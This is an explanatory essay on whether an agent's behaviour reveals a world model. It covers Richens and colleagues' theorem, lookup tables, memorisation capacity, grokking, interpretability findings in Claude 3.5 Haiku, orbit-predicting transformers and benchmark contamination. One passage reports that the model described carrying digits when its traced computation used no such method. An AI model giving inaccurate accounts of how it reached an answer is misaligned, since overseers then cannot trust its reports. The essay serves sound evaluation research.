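Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about their agents, because the agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure's estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

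### Why short-sighted agents reveal less

The theorem does not cover agents that are competent only at goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always makes the best choice. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same action whether its two options' chances of success were 70 and 40 per cent or 90 and 10 per cent.

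The heating controller predicts only one step ahead, and its behaviour does not reveal its predictions either. Suppose another controller with the same 20 °C target predicts that the room will warm by four degrees instead of two after an hour of heating, and cool by five instead of three after an hour without it. At 20 °C it expects 24 with the heating on and 15 with it off, so it heats. At 21 °C it expects 25 and 16, so it does not. It agrees with the original at every whole-degree reading, although at least one of them must have the wrong heating rule. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell which rule either controller used, or whether it used one at all.

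A system can make predictions that its behaviour does not reveal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can also miss what a more far-sighted agent knows if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it.

### What the procedure would find in a table

The procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it returns the same estimates for any two systems with the same policy. Suppose an engineer copies an optimal agent's choices into a table with a row for every combination of goal and history. The questioner would query the table about the icy square, see its answer switch from right to left at the same value of k, and get the same range for the probability.

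A finite table can meet the theorem's conditions, even though "eventually" sets no deadline and the table's rows run out, because the theorem allows some failures. In a finite environment, the chance that a successful attempt takes more than T steps shrinks towards zero as T grows, and there are only finitely many distinct goals of a given depth. A table that covers enough steps can therefore stay within any allowed failure rate above zero. It would be extremely large, but the theorem doesn't limit its size.

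Producing the estimate takes much less than a full table. With ten tries on the ice, the answer is in doubt only for values of k from 0 to 9. Someone could write those ten answers on a card, "right" for 0 to 6 and "left" for 7 to 9, and the procedure would recover the same range from the card. The card couldn't guide a robot, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it does contain information about the ice.

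The theorem thus shows that a policy contains information about the environment, but it does not show that the system plans. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use". Their claim that a capable agent "must have learned" a model goes further than the proof if it refers to the system under test. The engineer's table learned nothing, because the original agent had already done the learning. The theorem does support part of the broader answer to Garrabrant's question. A policy that succeeds at enough long-range goals has to match the environment in detail, and that match needs an explanation, whether the system's own learning, its design or extraordinary luck.

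A planner would also store the information differently from a lookup table. If the ice melted, someone could correct one number in the planner's model but would have to rewrite many rows of the table, as with the 25-cell maze. The procedure cannot detect this difference because it never alters the system's parts.

The estimates also match the real environment only if the agent is competent. If a box tossed a coin for each answer, the questioner could still calculate probabilities from its answers, but they would be worthless. Richens and colleagues mention that one could instead assume the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. The procedure then recovers those beliefs, but the questioner has assumed from the start that the agent has a world model.

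Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. A randomising robot might sometimes move left and sometimes right for the same k, so the questioner has to find out which move it makes more often. If δ is 0.2, the robot must favour the likelier alternative whenever that alternative's best chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. The extension requires δ to be below one half. Tossing a fair coin between the alternatives always gives the robot at least half the best possible chance of success, so with δ at one half it could meet the standard while its moves revealed nothing about the ice.

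Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement required. The result therefore applies to more systems, but it doesn't distinguish planners from lookup tables, because the new procedure also works by querying the policy.

### Predicting an agent after the environment changes

Competence at many goals in one environment doesn't show what an agent would do if the environment changed. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities they recover often don't determine which of two linked variables causes the other. A robot might have learned that a gate is usually open in dry weather, but not what would happen if someone propped it open in the rain.

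Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can predict an agent in new conditions. They assume that the agent is competent and that a world model guides its choices. They then work out which choices are compatible with every model the agent might have. This gives a range for how much better the agent expects one action to be than another. They call the agent "weakly predictable" in a situation if the observer can prove that at least one action is not the agent's best.

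An invented example shows how such a range can arise. A robot delivers parcels by a bridge or a tunnel, and has to choose before it can see the weather. A gate on the way is open on 80 per cent of days. In trials that assigned the routes at random, when the gate was open, the bridge worked 95 per cent of the time and the tunnel 20 per cent. The robot's model matches these records, and the robot takes whichever route it thinks is more likely to work. Its owner now tells it that the gate will stay open permanently.

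On the 80 per cent of days when the gate would have been open anyway, the robot should expect the same results as before. The records don't show what it expects on the other days. Perhaps it believes that the gate used to close in storms, and that storms also affect the routes. On those days its model could give either route any chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent:

| Days when the gate used to be open | Expected success by bridge | Expected success by tunnel |
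|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% to 96% | 16% to 36% |
| 30% | 28.5% to 98.5% | 6% to 76% |

In the first row, the tunnel's best case is worse than the bridge's worst case, so the observer can predict that the robot will take the bridge. In the second row, the ranges overlap, so a robot that fitted all the records could choose either route. With these success rates, the observer can make this prediction only if the gate used to be open on more than about 57 per cent of days.

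Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are tight, meaning that nobody could narrow them without more data or assumptions. According to their poster, allowing for an agent that is only roughly competent loosens the bounds, while knowing something about the agent's beliefs about causes can narrow them. For instance, suppose the observer knew that the robot believed the gate used to open at random. The robot would then expect the remaining days to be like the others, so the observer could predict that it would choose the bridge however rarely the gate had been open.

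We can't use these predictions to determine whether the robot has a world model, because we assumed it has one when we made them. A lookup table that pairs the owner's announcement with taking the bridge would also send the robot over the bridge. If the robot took the tunnel in the first case, at least one of our assumptions would be false, but we couldn't tell from that choice alone whether the robot had a mistaken model, chose badly or had no model at all.

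## What this implies for judging AI systems

An observer who sees only a robot's choices may be unable to tell whether the robot has a world model. Developers of a language model can study more than its answers, because they can read and change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Claims about how a model produces its answers need evidence beyond the answers themselves. This applies both to the common criticism that a language model "only memorises" and to admirers' claim that it must reason because it scores well.

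### Why no language model is a complete table

A prompt of 20 tokens is about 15 English words long. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of that length. A complete lookup table would need a row for each.

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) distinguishes the information a model contains about its particular training data, called "unintended memorization", from the information it contains about the process that generated the data, called "generalization". If the data have no pattern, as when someone assigns labels at random, there is nothing to generalise, so everything the model gets right beyond chance must be stored. Using this approach, the paper estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

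At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the model has room for about 230 billion one-token answers. That would cover every prompt of one or two tokens, but fewer than one in 500 three-token prompts.

Most strings of 20 random tokens are gibberish, so a fairer comparison would count only prompts that people might type. Using Shieber's figure of five bits per English word, there are about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², likely texts of 15 words. Storing one bit for each would take about ten billion times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model.

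The figure of 3.6 bits doesn't apply to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-label test on another family of models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier studies. The conclusion holds whichever estimate is right, because a parameter stored as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the model would be about two billion times too small.

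Language models are not complete tables of their possible conversations. This doesn't affect Hoel's argument about consciousness, which requires only that someone could define such a table.

### Stored answers combined with shallow rules

A more realistic suspicion is that a model has stored many answers and covers the gaps with shallow rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe and criticise a view of this kind. On that view, a model mainly counts which words tend to follow which. It might complete "The best pet is a" with "dog" because "dog" followed those words most often in its training data. Such a model would be a real-world approximation of Block's machine.

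Models can store a lot. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it went through them 100 times in training. Many facts, such as people's birth dates, have to be stored because no rule generates them, so memorising them isn't cheating.

Shallow rules are harder to detect than memorized answers because they also work on new questions. Suppose a test asks for 37 × 43 and offers the answers 1,587, 1,591 and 2,591. Someone could notice that 7 × 3 ends in 1 and that 40 × 40 is 1,600, and pick 1,591 without doing the multiplication. A better test would offer 1,581, 1,591 and 1,601, because all three end in 1 and are close to 1,600. A test can show that a system does more than apply a particular shallow rule only if it includes questions on which that rule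 gives a wrong answer or no answer.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, tested whether models could use invented facts they had just learned. In one example, the film director Paxton presents a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. They trained ten open models on 500 such facts, each worded in ten ways, and asked the models to complete the sentences. The models gave the exact words 76 to 87 per cent of the time. But when asked to name the person in a particular role, such as the director who presented the concept to Helen and Blake, they were right only 10 to 24 per cent of the time. Training on some of the role questions raised the best score on the others to 31 per cent.

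One would expect this if the models had mostly stored strings of words. But the training method may explain part of the gap. Ma and colleagues split each sentence after its first verb, gave the model the beginning and trained it to produce the rest. In the example, "Paxton" comes in the beginning, so the model was trained to produce "Helen" and "Blake" but not "Paxton", the name it would later need. The largest model also had only 14 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a model can recite a fact without being able to answer a simple question about it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in larger models or with facts learned in other ways.

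### A network that stopped memorising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) watched a small network change from storing answers to calculating them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, on addition modulo 113, the clock arithmetic from the earlier example. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing.

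The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums left out of the training data. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". The network could not have retrieved these answers, because they were never in its training data.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it calculated them. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with identities such as

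cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score for c reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But at a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, but at frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, 45 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals about 1.4.

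To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's activity. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed the other 95 per cent of the frequencies, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed. This is much stronger evidence for the account than a high score, because it shows that the network's answers depend on the steps of the calculation.

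The network stopped memorising even though it had room for the whole table of answers. Given the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report, it had about 227,000 parameters. Even at 0.78 bits each, these could have held about 177,000 bits, roughly twice what the table needs. The network made the change only when it was trained with regularisation, a method that in this case keeps pushing parameters towards zero.

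Morris and colleagues observed a different route to generalisation in language models. Their models memorised training data until they reached capacity, then stored less about that particular data as they began to generalise.

The addition network also changed more gradually than its test scores did. The circuit that calculates sums formed gradually while the network still relied on stored answers, and scores on new sums jumped only later, as training removed those answers. An examiner who looked only at those scores would have missed the circuit while it was forming.

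Two networks with the same scores might work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for the same task. A perfect score on new sums shows that a network calculates the answers, but finding out how requires examining the network's internals.

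### Stored sums inside a larger calculation

Full language models are much harder to take apart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a partial copy of it from "features", units that often correspond to recognisable ideas such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced how features influenced each other in the copy, then tested the results by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

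When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another set works out the last digit, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 by promoting answers that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features that link pairs of inputs to results "lookup table" features, and say that the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. That table needs 100 entries, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. The model retrieves a stored result and uses it as one step in a calculation, much as people do when they add on paper.

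The model also uses the same feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the model was about to write the year, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. If the model had simply stored the whole reference, we would not expect changing an addition feature to alter the year in this way.

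When researchers asked a language model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. They had traced the model's computation and found no such method. A model can learn to write explanations from the ones people write, so its explanation of its own answer is poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

Another test used the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have stored that sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas at the intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so one answer can come from both at once.

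### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces text one token at a time, but it seems to prepare possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

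These features affected the whole line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also tested a sample of 25 poems by inserting features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, where the features were normally active.

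Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, and the model does settle on a likely ending early and choose words that lead to it. The experiments show that the model has two candidate endings available, but not that it works out a line for each and prefers the better one, as a predictive agent would. It might instead pick whichever rhyme is more strongly associated with the first line, then write towards it.

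"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents selective evidence. It reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined, and that its method for tracing a model's computation gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from those successes. When the method finds nothing, the model may be retrieving an answer, or it may be calculating in a way the method can't detect.

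### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue against the view that models only continue familiar word patterns. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the middle level, it connects facts about things and tracks changes. At the highest level, it replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that links them, as the modular addition network did.

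The main example of the lowest level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in an earlier Claude model in 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, as well as indicating what it has read.

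Whether this counts as "understanding" depends partly on one's theory of understanding, and Block could accept all the findings and still not call it that. But the findings undermine the comparison between AI systems and his lookup table, which has no shared state that could change its replies on many subjects at once.

Beckmann and Queloz say that the shallow mechanisms remain alongside the more sophisticated ones. They recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task instead of asking whether language models in general understand. The Dallas example supports that advice, because the model used both a shortcut and a two-step chain even for one short sentence.

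### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can also calculate new answers correctly without using the principle a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

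Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that gives the force between two bodies, F, in terms of their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it further on a few correct forces, then had it predict the rest. Those few examples should have been enough if its existing knowledge were organised around Newton's law, but its predictions were poor.

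They then used a program to search for formulas that describe the model's predictions of the force's strength in five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample. In one, the force depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The results were similar for the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves usually suggested legal moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, a model often placed some of the pieces wrongly, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board were the same as on the real one. It seems to have kept roughly as much information as it needed to choose a legal next move. This is enough for the original task, but not for a new one such as working out which player has more pieces.

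Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with gravity came partly from how Vafa and colleagues set up their model. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no information at the start that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned only a distorted map of space, which made distances hard to calculate.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates and added random errors to the positions during training so the models would learn to recover from small mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. They could read the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) from the internal activity of a model limited to two positions. They could read the force less accurately from a model that used 100 positions, but could recover the dimensions of the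 ellipse (R² of about 0.998).

The model that used 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of errors. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked this model, which fits ellipses, over the one whose internal activity matched Newton's law more closely.

A model that fits an ellipse to a planet it has never encountered isn't retrieving a stored orbit, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe fitting ellipses as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". The model's method is narrower than the Newtonian model's, though, and may fail if, for example, a second star pulls the planet off its ellipse. As with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, finding information about the world in the Newtonian model doesn't show how the model uses it. Liu and colleagues didn't report changing the force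 inside the model to see whether its predictions changed.

### When the answers are in the training data

Vafa and colleagues could be sure that their test orbits were new to the model because they had simulated them, but nobody can be as sure that test questions are new to a language model trained on much of the public internet. The questions in a public test, or benchmark, may end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A model may then be able to retrieve answers that it would otherwise have to work out.

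SWE-bench Verified, once a leading programming benchmark, uses tests to check whether a model can fix problems in real open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every leading model examined could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, the models that could reproduce fixes were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

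Remembering a fix was especially helpful because many of the tests were faulty. Some checked for details that the task never mentioned, so a program could solve the stated problem and still fail. A model that had stored the original fix could supply those details. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them. That figure does not cover the whole benchmark, although The Decoder reports it as if it did.

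A simple calculation shows how much contamination could matter. Suppose a model always solves the problems whose answers it has stored. If those make up a fraction c of the benchmark and its overall score is s, then its success rate on the remaining problems is

u = (s − c) / (1 − c).

A model with a score of 80 per cent could therefore have very different abilities:

| Problems with stored answers | Success rate on the rest |
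|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% |

OpenAI's finding doesn't show which row is closest to the truth for any model. A model that reproduces some fixes must have trained on them, but it might have succeeded without that training. OpenAI concluded that better scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in programming ability. That conclusion is about the benchmark and doesn't imply that the models can't program.

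OpenAI at first encouraged other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Better programming or training data that contained more of the answers could produce such a rise, and the pass rates alone don't distinguish between these causes.

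Questions that were written after a model's training ended, or that have been kept private, avoid the simplest form of contamination. Unsolved problems are better still, provided someone has checked for overlooked solutions already in print. But even a new question can closely resemble an old one. If examiners change only the names and numbers in a familiar puzzle, a model may solve it with a stored method that would fail if they changed the puzzle's structure.

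### Two AIs with the same score

Suppose engineers train two AIs on the same task. One learns to compute the right response, while the other stores a table of responses. If the engineers test them only on inputs in the table, the two AIs will get identical scores.

For example, suppose two AIs train on the 3,830 sums that Nanda and colleagues used. The first learns to add on the 113-hour clock. The second stores the answers and guesses on any other sum. Both get every training sum right. On 100 sums chosen at random from the whole clock, the first gets all 100 right, while the second gets about 31 right on average. If the examiner uses only new sums, the second has about one chance in 3 × 10²⁰ of getting ten in a row right.

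Both AIs really can answer the training sums, and a person who needs only those answers can rely on either. Only the first can be expected to get the other 8,939 sums right, because it is known to compute the sum. The score on the training sums gives no reason to expect this of either AI.

If the second AI had stored all 12,769 answers, a user who wanted only answers would have no practical reason to prefer one AI over the other. But most requests to a system that holds conversations or writes software will be new in some respect, so the reasons for expecting it to succeed in new cases matter a great deal.

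Someone who says that a model "only memorises" is predicting how it will do on new questions. If they mean that the model contains a complete table, the storage figures rule that out. If they mean that it has stored the answers to a particular benchmark, they should expect its score to fall on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the score doesn't fall, they need to name a shallow rule that would explain the success and find questions where that rule fails. Otherwise "it memorised something similar" can explain any result, just as "a table could do it" can.

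A high score is also not enough to show that a model reasons. The score measures how often the model succeeded on those questions under those conditions. Success on new questions is evidence against retrieval, but as the orbit experiments show, it doesn't identify the method. Concluding that the model uses a particular chain of steps requires evidence such as the experiment in which altering an intermediate step changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as the chain predicts. Even that would support a claim about only one task in one model, and a user who relied on the same model for a different task would need a further reason to do so.

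The same distinction applies to tests for dangerous behaviour. A model that refuses every harmful request on a safety test might have learned to recognise the wording of familiar requests, or it might work out what harm a request could cause. A model of either kind would pass, but only the second would be likely to refuse a harmful request in unfamiliar words. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities isn't conclusive either, because an ability may start to form before scores improve. The addition network was already forming its circuit while it still failed on new sums.
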